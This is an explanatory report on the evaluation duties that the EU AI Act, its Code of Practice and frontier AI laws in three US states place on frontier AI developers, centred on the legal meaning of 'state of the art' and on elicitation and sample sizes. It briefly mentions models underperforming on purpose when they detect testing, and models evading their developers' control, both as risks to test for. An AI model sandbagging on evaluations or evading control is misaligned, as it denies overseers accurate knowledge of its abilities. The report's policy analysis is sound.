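# State-of-the-art evaluation duties in frontier AI law and codes of practice

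## What are these evaluation duties, and whom do they bind?

Several governments now require developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, to test them for dangerous abilities or to publish how they do so. The European Union acted first, with its AI Act of 2024. The Act states its duties for these models briefly, and a Code of Practice drafted by independent experts explains them in detail. In this report, "the Code" means its Safety and Security chapter, the only one that deals with dangerous abilities; the other two cover transparency and copyright. California, New York and Illinois followed with laws in 2025 and 2026.

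All of these instruments target a short list of severe harms. The Code, whose text is available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four that every developer following it must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, manipulation of whole populations or powerful decision-makers, and loss of human control over a model. The state laws address "catastrophic risk", a concept that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds virtually identical in all three states. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons assistance, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that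 evades its developer's or user's control. The state laws have no direct counterpart to the Code's category of mass manipulation.

### What a model evaluation is

A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do, tends to do or could cause, in order to judge risk. For example, a developer may want to know whether its new model could help an attacker break into computer systems. Its testers build a small network of machines, sealed off from the internet, and leave a security flaw in one of them. Behind the flaw they put a file containing a secret string of text. They then give the model a command line and tell it to find the string. The model solves the task if it returns the right string, so the testers don't have to debate the quality of its answer. They run dozens of such tasks, from ones a student could finish in minutes to long chains of steps that would take a professional days, and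 record the share that the model solves.

A score alone doesn't establish whether a model poses the cyber risk the Code describes, which is significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors or significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. A model does neither if it solves only tasks for which free hacking tools already exist, but it plainly lowers the barriers significantly if it lets a novice complete an intrusion that used to take a skilled team. Testers therefore also need to know roughly what attackers can do without the model. They may use other methods to find out, such as a human uplift study, which compares people working with the model to people working without it.

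The same model can score very differently depending on how hard the testers try. If it succeeds at a task one time in ten, a single attempt will usually fail, but ten independent attempts have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of producing at least one success. A real attacker can make ten attempts. Better tools, further training on hacking problems and more computing time to reason can also raise the score. A model whose safety training makes it refuse to hack will fail every task, but anyone who steals the model or gets around its refusals can still use its hacking ability.

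Elicitation is the technical work of bringing out a model's full abilities in a test. The Code ties it to accurately measuring everything the model "can likely" attain. Under-elicitation is testing that makes a model look less capable than it is. It is hard to spot from the outside because a success proves that the model has an ability, but a failure proves only that these testers did not bring it out with their set-up and budget.

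Developers also have incentives not to test thoroughly. Good elicitation takes staff time and computing power, and it may produce a finding that delays a launch, so a developer may stop early without acting in bad faith. The model may also under-perform because it detects that it is under evaluation, which the Code includes in its definition of deception. Testing was already weak in mid-2025, just before the EU duties began to apply. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism, and even the tests they did report appeared to lack validity. A law that required only "an evaluation" would have changed little, because a weak test would have met the requirement.

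### Duties of process and duties of result

Legal duties come in two broad kinds. An obligation of result is a duty to bring about or prevent an outcome. A courier who promises delivery by Friday breaks the promise if the parcel arrives on Monday, however carefully he drove. A process obligation is a duty to act in a certain way, whatever the outcome. A restaurant that must check its refrigerators and log the temperature every day breaches that duty if it skips the checks, even if no customer falls ill. If it does every check properly and a customer still falls ill, it has kept this particular duty.

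The evaluation duties are process obligations. Under the Code, a developer must conduct evaluations of a certain quality before it puts a model on the market, but it does not guarantee that they will find every danger or that nobody will misuse the model. The rule closest to an obligation of result allows a developer to proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, though the developer sets the criteria and makes the determination itself, within limits.

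New York's legislature at first went further than California's. The version of the RAISE Act that the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* compared with the Californian law would have prohibited the deployment of any model posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", whatever testing had been done. The Governor then negotiated amendments, and the current version follows California's approach of published frameworks and reports.

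The argument for process starts from how rare the harms are. Suppose careless testing leaves one developer with a 1-in-100 chance of a catastrophe each year, while careful testing brings another's down to 1 in 1,000. After ten years, the careless developer has a 90% chance of a spotless record and the careful one a 99% chance. A regulator who looked only at the records would learn almost nothing about which was which, despite the tenfold difference in danger. Road safety authorities can infer the quality of brakes from the number of crashes, but AI regulators will, with luck, have no catastrophes to count.

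The severity of the risks also favours duties that apply before harm occurs. Duties that apply only afterwards rely on deterrence and compensation, which are of little use against a mass-casualty attack. The Code's list of typical features of systemic risks includes that they can materialise faster than mitigations can respond and may be impossible to reverse. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from the scientific data. Its recital on serious incidents adds a practical reason: the relevant information may be scattered or overwritten by the time a developer learns that something has gone wrong, so record-keeping has to be in place beforehand.

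Lawmakers had little choice but to regulate process. A restaurant inspector knows what temperature a refrigerator should be, but nobody has an equally settled figure for how many attempts, tools or weeks of work are needed to test a model's hacking ability adequately. Any figure written into a statute today would soon be wrong. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), a policy brief on the European rules, describes the general dilemma: specific rules go out of date before anyone can apply them, and vague ones leave companies guessing what compliance means. Europe and the American states resolved this dilemma differently.

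### The instruments

The AI Act came first, on 13 June 2024. Its Article 55 places four duties on providers of models "with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. According to CSET's summary, these providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The wording is deliberately broad. Europe would normally leave the detail to its standardisation bodies, but they take years, so the Code serves as a stopgap until standards are ready. According to Soder and Prović, 13 experts led the work over eleven months, with more than 1,000 participants and four rounds of drafting. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025.

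The Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps in which engineers measure training. A provider can rebut this presumption, because the legal test is whether the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The threshold is much broader than this test. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes alongside the text, the chairs of the drafting group wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties. By July 2025, according to Soder and Prović, the threshold captured about 33 models, though one provider may have several, so the figures are not directly comparable. The chairs cited estimates of hundreds of such models within a few years and urged the Commission to raise the threshold, add other criteria or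 make the presumption easier to contest. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation.

California was next, with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a more demanding bill, SB 1047. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment that put it in its current form on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois was last, with SB 315, officially titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly).

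Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the three states' threshold definitions "materially identical". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and later fine-tuning by the developer counts towards the total. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model and whose annual revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only these large developers have the heavier duties, including the duty to have a framework (written rules for assessing and managing severe risks). A company with a frontier model but low revenue therefore escapes most of the states' evaluation duties, whereas in Europe low revenue at most entitles it to simpler reporting. A company whose largest model took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations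 to train is presumptively covered in Europe but falls outside all three state laws, however high its revenue.

| Instrument | Signed or published | In force | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk; presumption above 10^25 operations |
| The Code | 10 July 2025 | Voluntary | Signatories that provide such a model |
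| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations; framework duty only with revenue above $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Sent to the governor 26 June 2026; now Public Act 104-0538 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 | Same thresholds as California |

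The EU imposes an external standard by requiring evaluations to be "at least state-of-the-art", which in the Code means at the forefront of the field, beyond what providers already accept as best practice. US states mainly hold large developers to standards the developers have written and published themselves. In New York, a large developer must "implement, publish, and adhere to" its own framework, according to Davis Polk's summary of the law in *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026).

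Where a company has its headquarters matters little to whether these duties bind it. The Illinois law covers large developers that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly within the state. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three laws to work as a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models everywhere. Congress could still override the laws, but had not done so as of late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the main attempts to override state AI laws had come from the executive branch and its agencies. The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, was under revision to let more protective state laws stand.

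### Who has signed the Code

State law binds every developer above the thresholds, but the Code binds only its signatories. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, IBM, Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Dweve, AI Studio Delta and Open Hippo. Not all of these companies have the evaluation duty, because the Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and a company may sign the whole Code without having such a model.

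xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed the Safety and Security chapter alone. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules, but on evaluations it has made the same commitment as OpenAI or Google.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after publication, that it would not sign the code, according to *AI Act* (2025) by the French law firm UGGC Avocats. Its name is still missing from the Commission's list. Meta has since joined a different European code, on labelling AI-generated content, according to Bug's Croatian news report *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika*. That code does not cover testing for dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list either, but that alone does not show that they refused to sign.

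The AI Act still binds companies that don't sign the Code. If Meta places a model with systemic risk on the European market, it must evaluate that model and satisfy the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, that its own methods are good enough.

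## What does "state of the art" mean in law?

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". As part of the evaluation, the provider must conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model or try to make it misbehave. The 68 terms defined in Article 3 do not include "state of the art".

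The wording combines standard protocols with the forefront of the field, and the two rarely go together. A protocol becomes standard only after many organisations have tried it, debated it and agreed on one version, whereas the newest methods in a young field have few users. A provider therefore has to choose between older methods that have a standard protocol and the newest methods, which have none. In April 2025, four months before the duty began to apply, a post on the constitutional law forum Verfassungsblog (2025) described the talks on general-purpose AI at the international and European standards bodies as still early and mostly informal.

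Two readings ease the tension. "Standardised" may describe how a provider runs a test rather than who approved it. The provider would write the procedure down and apply it to every model in the same way, so that it can compare the results. A laboratory could then standardise a method it invented last month. Alternatively, "reflecting" may allow for a delay, so that a protocol might trail the state of the art by some years, as a textbook trails current research. Nothing in the Act rules out this second reading, which leaves providers with a much weaker duty.

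The Code avoids the problem by leaving the word "standardised" out of its evaluation measure. It requires reproducibility instead, so that other researchers can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and it mentions technical standards only as one way of showing this. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) stayed closer to the Act. It also proposed that evaluations be "portable", or easy for outside researchers to run on their own systems, and suggested that larger companies make a quarter of their evaluations fully portable. The final Code has no separate portability requirement.

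### The Code's ladder

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, defines "state of the art" as the middle level in a hierarchy of standards. The lowest level is "best practice", which covers the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best at a given time. Only providers' acceptance counts, so a method that every academic expert prefers is not best practice until the companies take it up. A mediocre method can also qualify if a handful of competitors are content with it.

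The glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". It doesn't require providers to accept a method, but it also doesn't identify anyone else whose acceptance would count. "More innovative" methods go beyond the state of the art, which is slightly puzzling because nothing should lie beyond a forefront. The most likely candidates are methods that a provider has developed itself and believes are better, but that nobody else has confirmed.

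A measure is "appropriate" if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whichever rung of the ladder it is on. Most of the Code's duties on safeguards use this word. Measure 3.2 instead requires model evaluations to be "at least state-of-the-art", and the Code sets the same minimum for modelling and estimating risks. For example, a signatory's filter for blocking requests for help with weapons may be ordinary best practice if it is good enough, but the tests of whether it works must use at least state-of-the-art techniques.

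There is good reason to be stricter about tests than about safeguards, because a provider can judge whether a modest safeguard is enough only if it knows how dangerous the model is. If the test was weak, every later decision will be based on the same mistake, and the provider will have no way of noticing.

Recital (a) of the Code recognises that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. On its face, this concerns the word "appropriate", whereas Measure 3.2 states its minimum without exception. A signatory could still argue that the recital governs the whole chapter, because the Code calls for interpretation in light of its purpose, and an elaborate test for a risk already ruled out serves no purpose.

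Even on that generous reading, the exception is narrow. If a model fails nearly all of an old set of hacking exercises, the result doesn't conclusively rule out a cyber risk, because better elicitation might have changed it. The exception fits cases where the model lacks something the harm requires and no amount of elicitation could supply it. The recital also covers only ruling a risk out. If a simple test has already shown that a model is dangerous, the provider cannot use the recital to skip a more advanced test, although the Code's principle of proportionality does allow the provider to avoid duplicating assessments that are still appropriate.

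### "Generally acknowledged" methods

The AI Act uses a different phrase for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes software for screening job applicants and some medical software. Under Article 8, their compliance depends partly on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, explains the Act's advance controls through the principles of precaution and proportionality. These can conflict here, because precaution favours a newer and more thorough method, while proportionality allows a provider to object to its cost.

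The phrase has a history in medical-device law. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, takes its definition from ISO/IEC Guide 63, a guide for people who write medical-device standards. Both describe the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability, based on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience". A note adds that it embodies what is currently and generally accepted as good practice, that it need not be the most technologically advanced solution, and that it is sometimes called the "generally acknowledged state of the art", the wording used in Article 8. A maker of insulin pumps must therefore keep up with the alarms that good manufacturers now fit, but does not have to include a sensor that one research hospital tried last year.

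This is close to what the Code calls best practice. "State of the art" therefore means the lower level in a medical device standard but the middle level in the Code.

Medicine has reason to prefer settled solutions, because a new device may have faults that only years of use reveal, and those faults could harm patients. This concern is weaker for model evaluations. A provider can run a new test alongside its old ones, and if the new test proves useless, the provider has lost some staff time and computing power. The exception is elicitation that makes the model more dangerous, for instance by training it further on hacking. The Code's second draft required extra security for such methods.

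For signatories, the Code's glossary answers whether Article 55 should be read like Article 8, but a company that has not signed, such as Meta, has only the Act's undefined phrase. Meta could argue that "standardised" has the same effect in Article 55 as "generally acknowledged" has in Article 8, so that accepted methods are enough. It could also borrow the Verfassungsblog post's complaint that the Code's third draft added requirements not found in the Act. The post's example was external evaluators, but the objection would apply equally to the glossary. The AI Office would reply that the legislature could have written "generally acknowledged" in Article 55, as it did in Article 8 and in Article 50 on marking AI-generated content, but did not. This reply is persuasive, though it doesn't explain why Article 55 includes "standardised".

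Data protection law falls in between. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to take the state of the art into account when they build privacy safeguards into their systems. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, reads this as a duty to keep up with the technology available on the market in its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020). It describes the state of the art as the level of technology that exists on the market and achieves the objective most effectively. A safeguard that was once adequate can become inadequate as technology advances, so an organisation that stops following developments may end up in breach without changing anything.

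The Board's test therefore depends on availability and effectiveness, and a product can pass it even if most organisations still use something less effective. But the Regulation only requires organisations to take the state of the art "into account", together with the cost of implementation and the risks to the people concerned. An organisation may therefore have good reasons to reject a product it knows to be the most effective. Measure 3.2 of the Code lists no such competing factors.

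### Kalkar

The Board drew its definition from a German case about a nuclear reactor. In the 1970s, West Germany was building a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fissile fuel than it uses, at Kalkar. A nearby farmer challenged the construction permit, and the administrative court hearing his case asked the Federal Constitutional Court whether the Atomic Energy Act was constitutional in allowing such reactors. Under the Act, an applicant could get a licence only if it had taken the precautions against damage that were necessary according to the "state of science and technology", but the Act did not list these precautions.

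The Constitutional Court upheld the provision on 8 August 1978 (BVerfGE 49, 89). In its decision, the court compared three formulas that German statutes use to refer to technical knowledge and explained what each requires an authority or court to find out.

Under the "generally recognised rules of technology" standard, the authority only has to establish the prevailing opinion among technical practitioners. It can survey what competent engineers do and check whether the applicant does the same. The drawback is that the law always lags behind technical development.

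The "state of technology" test sets the legal standard at the front of technical development, because general recognition and a record of practical success are no longer decisive on their own. This makes the authority's job harder, since it must engage with engineers' disputes, rather than just follow the majority view, to work out what is technically necessary, suitable, appropriate and avoidable.

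The "state of science and technology", the standard in the Atomic Energy Act, is stricter still. The applicant must take every precaution that is necessary according to the latest scientific knowledge. If engineers cannot yet build one of them, the authority must refuse the licence. The authority therefore has to deal with scientific disputes as well as technical ones.

The farmer's case raised the same objection that people now make to the Code's standard, that nobody can tell from the text what it requires. The court accepted the open wording because Parliament had taken the fundamental decision itself, by permitting nuclear power and making protection from its dangers a purpose of the Act, and because the executive was better placed than the legislature to keep the details up to date. It thought fixed safety rules, if anyone could write them at all, would be more likely to hinder than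 promote technical progress and the protection suited to it. An open standard let the protection of fundamental rights keep up with new knowledge, which the court called "dynamic" protection. Citizens could not demand absolute safety, since that would rule out almost any use of technology. They had to live with the uncertainties that remained beyond what the court called the threshold of practical reason.

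Much of this reasoning fits AI evaluation, where a fixed list of tests would become outdated even faster than a list of reactor parts. But under the Atomic Energy Act, a licensing authority applied the open standard and had to be satisfied before anyone built the plant. Under the Code, the provider interprets the standard first, and the AI Office then reviews what the provider did. The court accepted a vague standard applied by an authority that could refuse a licence, so its decision is a weaker precedent for letting the company that wants to launch a model apply one.

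### Where the Code's definition belongs

Kalkar's scale is useful for comparing standards, although the decision has no authority over the meaning of an EU statute, which must be the same in every member state. "Best practice" in the Code corresponds roughly to the generally recognised rules of technology, except that the Code considers only the opinion of providers, not of practitioners at large. The Code's "state of the art" falls towards the upper end of the state of technology.

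The glossary supports this placement because it sets the standard at the forefront and makes general acceptance insufficient, as the German court did for the state of technology. The German version of Article 55 also uses the court's term for that level, *Stand der Technik*.

Two features of the Code suggest that its standard is less strict than the state of science and technology, the strictest German formula, even though its definition includes the word "research". First, the Code leaves room above the state of the art for more innovative methods, whereas the German formula already demands everything that the latest science considers necessary. Second, Measure 3.2 requires providers to conduct evaluations, which they can do only with methods that somebody can carry out. If scientists agreed that a reliable test for some form of deception was necessary but nobody had invented one, a provider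 would not breach the evaluation duty by failing to run it.

The provider might still be unable to launch, because it must include a safety margin for gaps in its testing when it judges whether the risks are acceptable. If no existing test can settle whether a model is dangerous, the provider must widen that margin, possibly so far that it has to withhold the model. The result resembles the nuclear rule that a missing precaution leads to a refused licence, but it follows from the duty to judge risks and not from the definition of "state of the art".

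I place the definition towards the upper end because research and technology lie closer together in AI evaluation than in reactor engineering.

In AI evaluation, providers can put what researchers know into practice with little delay. An elicitation method often appears as a paper with its code attached, so another laboratory can try it the same week, whereas a finding about metal fatigue can take years to lead to a better valve.

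Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, point out that neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to determine which measures qualify as state of the art or how to settle competing claims. If best practice is what providers accept, measures that go beyond it need to be validated by someone else, and the memoR27s writers look to the wider community of experts, including academics and civil society. A summary of the memo, The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), lists peer review, independent reproduction and structured surveys of experts as ways to validate a claim.

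Eder and colleagues then propose three tests. A measure must be available, meaning that providers can feasibly adopt it. It must be proportionate, offering the best balance of effectiveness and burden, with more demanding measures justified where risks are high or uncertain. And someone other than the provider must be able to verify its merits. The availability test confirms that the standard is less demanding than the strictest Kalkar formula. The proportionality test is more debatable, because it brings cost into a definition that doesn't mention it. The Code's general principle of proportionality gives the test some support, but a provider could use the test to argue that best practice is enough. These proposals don't bind the AI Office.

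### The indicators that the drafters dropped

The drafters had earlier tried to make the standard more concrete. In the second draft, which the Commission published on 19 December 2024, an evaluation method was state of the art if most AI safety researchers would accept it as among the best indicators of what a model can do, tends to do or could cause. Benchmarks on which models already score close to the maximum did not qualify. This definition specified whose judgment mattered, but nobody had defined who counts as an AI safety researcher or how to poll them.

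The same draft attached numerical targets, called key performance indicators, to many of its measures. The drafters described them as preliminary. Those for evaluations included the following:

| What the indicator measured | Highest risk tier | Lower risk tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of evaluations that are state of the art | 80% | 50% |
| Share of relevant evaluations re-run every six months | 100% | 50% |
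| Engineering hours spent on elicitation, compared with the company's largest non-safety project | 75% | 33% |

Across all tiers, the target was also for 75% of the evaluations in a Model Report to show high validity and for all of them to report their uncertainty.

Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), removed every indicator and told readers not to expect any in the final version. They explained that they had "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead. The removal is consistent with two of their drafting principles. One was to avoid unnecessary proxy metrics, so that companies could not satisfy the letter of a measure while evading its purpose. The other was to balance specific commitments against the ability to update them quickly. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*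 (2025) also reports that the chairs stressed the need for flexibility as technology evolves. Both principles were already in the second draft, which still had indicators, so they explain why the drafters moved away from indicators better than why they did so in the third draft.

The worry about proxies was justified. Suppose a provider runs twelve evaluations for its highest risk tier and eight of them are state of the art. That is 67%, which is below the 80% target. If the provider deletes two of the weaker evaluations, it has eight out of ten and meets the target, although it now tests less than before. The target for engineering hours would have rewarded slow work and penalised a company that automated its elicitation. The 80% target would also have left the standard just as open to interpretation, because someone would still have had to decide which evaluations were state of the art.

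Removing the indicators nevertheless made compliance harder to check. A regulator can check a ratio of engineering hours against time sheets without settling a scientific dispute, and a company that spent 5% instead of 75% would have had to explain why. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the third draft as a shift from prescriptive rules to results-focused expectations. Providers did gain freedom over their methods, but they still have an obligation to follow a process, now without numerical indicators, rather than an obligation of result.

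### One new method under each definition

Suppose a laboratory publishes a new elicitation method for hacking tests. After each failed attempt, a second model reads the log and writes advice for the next attempt. On the laboratory's own model, the method raises the share of tasks solved from 20% to 45%. The paper comes with working code, but no other provider uses the method. A rival is about to evaluate its own new model and needs to know whether it must adopt the method.

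| Definition | Must the rival adopt the method? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| The Code: best practice | No | Providers have not accepted it |
| AI Act, Article 8, and ISO 14971 | No | One paper is not a consolidated finding |
| European Data Protection Board | It must consider the method, but may have grounds to decline | The method is available and effective, but cost also counts |
| Kalkar: generally recognised rules | No | It is not the prevailing opinion of practitioners |
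| Kalkar: state of technology | Yes, if it is suitable and its burden is reasonable | General recognition is unnecessary |
| Kalkar: state of science and technology | Yes, if the latest science considers it necessary | Difficulty in using it is no excuse |
| *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* | Yes, if it belongs to the best-known combination of techniques | Others have documented it and can reproduce it |
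| The Code: state of the art | Probably, unless the rival's own method is at least as effective | It is at the forefront, and attackers can use it |

The second draft had a separate test for elicitation, which gives a clearer answer than the draft's general definition. A provider would have had to match the best-known combination of techniques for its model or comparable models, including its own internal techniques and those that outsiders had documented and could reproduce. Applying this test to the new method would not have required polling AI safety researchers.

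The final Code has no "best-known combination" test, and a single paper reporting a better evaluation method may be wrong. The method may work only on the laboratory's own model, or others may fail to reproduce the gain. Under the verifiability test that Eder and colleagues propose, the method would not qualify until someone independent had confirmed the result. A rival that evaluated its model the day after publication could reasonably argue that the method was not yet state of the art.

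That argument would not settle what the rival must do, because the Code also requires elicitation to at least match what the relevant attackers could do. If the risk scenario involves a competent criminal group, its members can download the published code and use it on any model they can reach, even if experts are still debating the method. The rival would then have to match the method's effect even if the method fell short of the state of the art.

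The rival should try the method on its own model. If the score rises sharply, its earlier tests under-elicited the model, and it can no longer rely on them, whatever the method's legal status. If the score doesn't move, the rival has a documented reason for leaving the method out. It can also show that its existing set-up elicits capabilities equally well, since the Code prescribes a level of elicitation rather than a particular technique.

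The answer changes if the laboratory keeps its method secret. The method is then not available to other providers, because they don't know about it. The laboratory can't use that excuse, and it knows that its ordinary tests miss more than half of the tasks its model can solve. An evaluation that left out its own best method would hardly be at the forefront.

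## What must a developer do to meet the EU Code's evaluation standard?

The Code states its evaluation duty in the two paragraphs of Measure 3.2 and explains it in Appendix 3. Some requirements in the appendix stay much the same from year to year, while others tighten as methods improve.

| Part of Appendix 3 | Roughly fixed | Changes with the field |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour | Results must be valid and reproducible | How accurate a result can be |
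| Elicitation | Match relevant attackers and the expected use | At least state-of-the-art techniques against under-elicitation and deliberate underperformance |
| Tests of safeguards | Include attacks on the safeguards | At least state-of-the-art techniques |
| Staff and resources | Indicative qualifications; 20 business days as an example | Time needed for new methods |
| External evaluators | Required unless an exemption applies | Who is qualified and available |

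A signatory must meet this standard whenever it carries out a full risk assessment, which is required at least before it places a model on the market. During development it also runs "lighter-touch" evaluations, which can be automated and need not follow Appendix 3. The signatory chooses the trigger points for these, such as set dates or a certain amount of training, and justifies them in its Framework. Depending on the results, it tests more thoroughly or starts a full assessment. This is sensible, because a company can't stop for a month at every stage of training. But it also means staff may use a very capable model internally for a long time before anyone tests it to the full standard.

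As an example of what the full standard involves, suppose a provider has finished training a model and wants to release it. Under its Framework, the model reaches a higher cyber risk tier once it can solve 30% of a set of intrusion tasks, a threshold the provider chose itself. The provider must then add stronger safeguards. CSET (2025) considers it an important check that providers define their tiers in advance, because they then can't adjust their risk tolerance just before a launch. This check is weakened because a signatory can update its Framework if it records how and why.

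### Choosing the tests

Measure 3.2 lets the provider choose its methods, as long as they suit the model and the risk. Its examples include question-and-answer sets, benchmarks, red-teaming (testers acting as attackers), human uplift studies, simulations and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a harmful trait to study it.

The provider must base the evaluation's design partly on information that doesn't come from the model, such as incident databases, expert interviews and research on competing models. Suppose the incident records show that most intruders get in with stolen passwords. A test made up entirely of software flaws would miss the most common route. A written quiz about hacking would be easier to produce, but it would measure the model's knowledge rather than its ability to carry out an attack. The provider therefore builds 50 practical tasks,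 some with software flaws and some with leaked passwords.

The provider must also do some open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model's behaviour without a fixed list of tasks. A task set can only reveal abilities that its designers thought to test. If the model is left to explore a practice network, it might ignore the planted flaw and send a simulated administrator a convincing email asking for access. That result can't be expressed as a percentage, but it shows that the task set omits a route that works. The Code doesn't specify how much open-ended testing is enough, so a provider could spend an afternoon or a month on it.

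### How many tasks are enough?

Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as scientifically possible within the test setting and free from flaws in method that could undermine them. The glossary's examples of how to show this include large enough sample sizes, measures of statistical significance and power, repeated runs under different conditions and close inspection of what the model did. Another example is keeping test data out of training, since a model trained on the solutions may just reproduce them.

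The model solves 10 of the 50 tasks, or 20%. This is below the 30% tier, but the tasks are only a sample of the intrusions the model might attempt. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the true success rates compatible with a result, runs from about 11% to 33%, so the model may already have reached the tier.

| Tasks | Solved | Score | 95% Wilson interval | Entirely below 30%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
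| 50 | 10 | 20% | 11% to 33% | No |
| 85 | 17 | 20% | 13% to just under 30% | Yes, barely |
| 500 | 100 | 20% | 17% to 24% | Yes |
| 900 | 243 | 27% | 24% to just under 30% | Yes, barely |

Whether a sample is large enough therefore depends on the decision it is used for. Showing that a model is below the tier at this level of confidence takes about 85 tasks if it scores 20% and about 900 if it scores 27%. The provider can't know the score in advance, but it can calculate the test's statistical power. If the model's true success rate were exactly 30%, it would have about an 8% chance of solving 10 or fewer of 50 tasks, and so of looking safer than it is. With 500 tasks, the chance of a score of 20% or less would be negligible.

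The Code lets the provider choose the confidence level. The upper end of an 80% interval for the 50-task result is about 28%, so a provider that chose 80% could stop at 50 tasks. The Code also doesn't specify whether to compare the tier with the score or with the top of the interval, though its required safety margin favours the top. A provider that relied on the 20% score alone would have to explain where else it had allowed for the uncertainty.

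The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent. If the provider turns 50 tasks into 500 by making slight changes to them, it learns little more than it did from the original 50. Running the same 50 tasks ten times has a similar limitation, because it reduces the random variation in the model's results on each task but not the variation that comes from which tasks the provider happened to choose.

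External validity means the results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A provider can show this by documenting the test environment, how varied it is and where it differs from the real world. The practice network has no security staff watching for intruders, which makes the tasks easier than real attacks. But a real attacker could help the model whenever it got stuck, which the test doesn't allow. The provider should record both differences, but it has no formula for adjusting the score to account for them.

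Under the glossary, a provider can make its evaluation reproducible by releasing the data, code and elicitation techniques securely to the AI Office instead of publishing all the tasks. Publication would be the easiest way to let anyone repeat the test, but the tasks might then end up in the training data of future models, which would undermine internal validity.

### Bringing out the model's full abilities

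Suppose the provider builds 450 more tasks and the model solves 100 of the 500. The interval now runs from 17% to 24%, well below the tier. But the testers used the version meant for customers and allowed one attempt per task. They read the logs and find that the model refused some tasks and failed others because a software tool crashed. They fix the tool, switch to a version without safety training, give the model more computing time and allow five attempts. It now solves 170 tasks, or 34%, with an interval from about 30% to 38%.

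The model has very probably reached the tier. The larger sample made the first score more precise but did not correct for under-elicitation. The provider should also have stated in its Framework how many attempts the 30% figure assumes. Otherwise, it could choose whichever number gave the more convenient answer.

Appendix 3.2 requires at least state-of-the-art techniques that minimise the risk of under-elicitation. Its examples include further training, better prompts, and changes to computing time, rate limits and tools. They also include scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan and act over many steps. Companies already use some of these techniques. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight companies' testing with the appendix, records weapons tests scored on five attempts and cyber tests with flexible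 limits on how much text a model may generate.

The appendix then sets two minimums that depend less on the latest research. The provider's elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could do, and it must match how people are likely to use the model. If the provider plans to sell the model as a coding agent that works for hours with its own command line, the testers must give it equivalent tools and time. The same applies even to integrations the provider is only considering.

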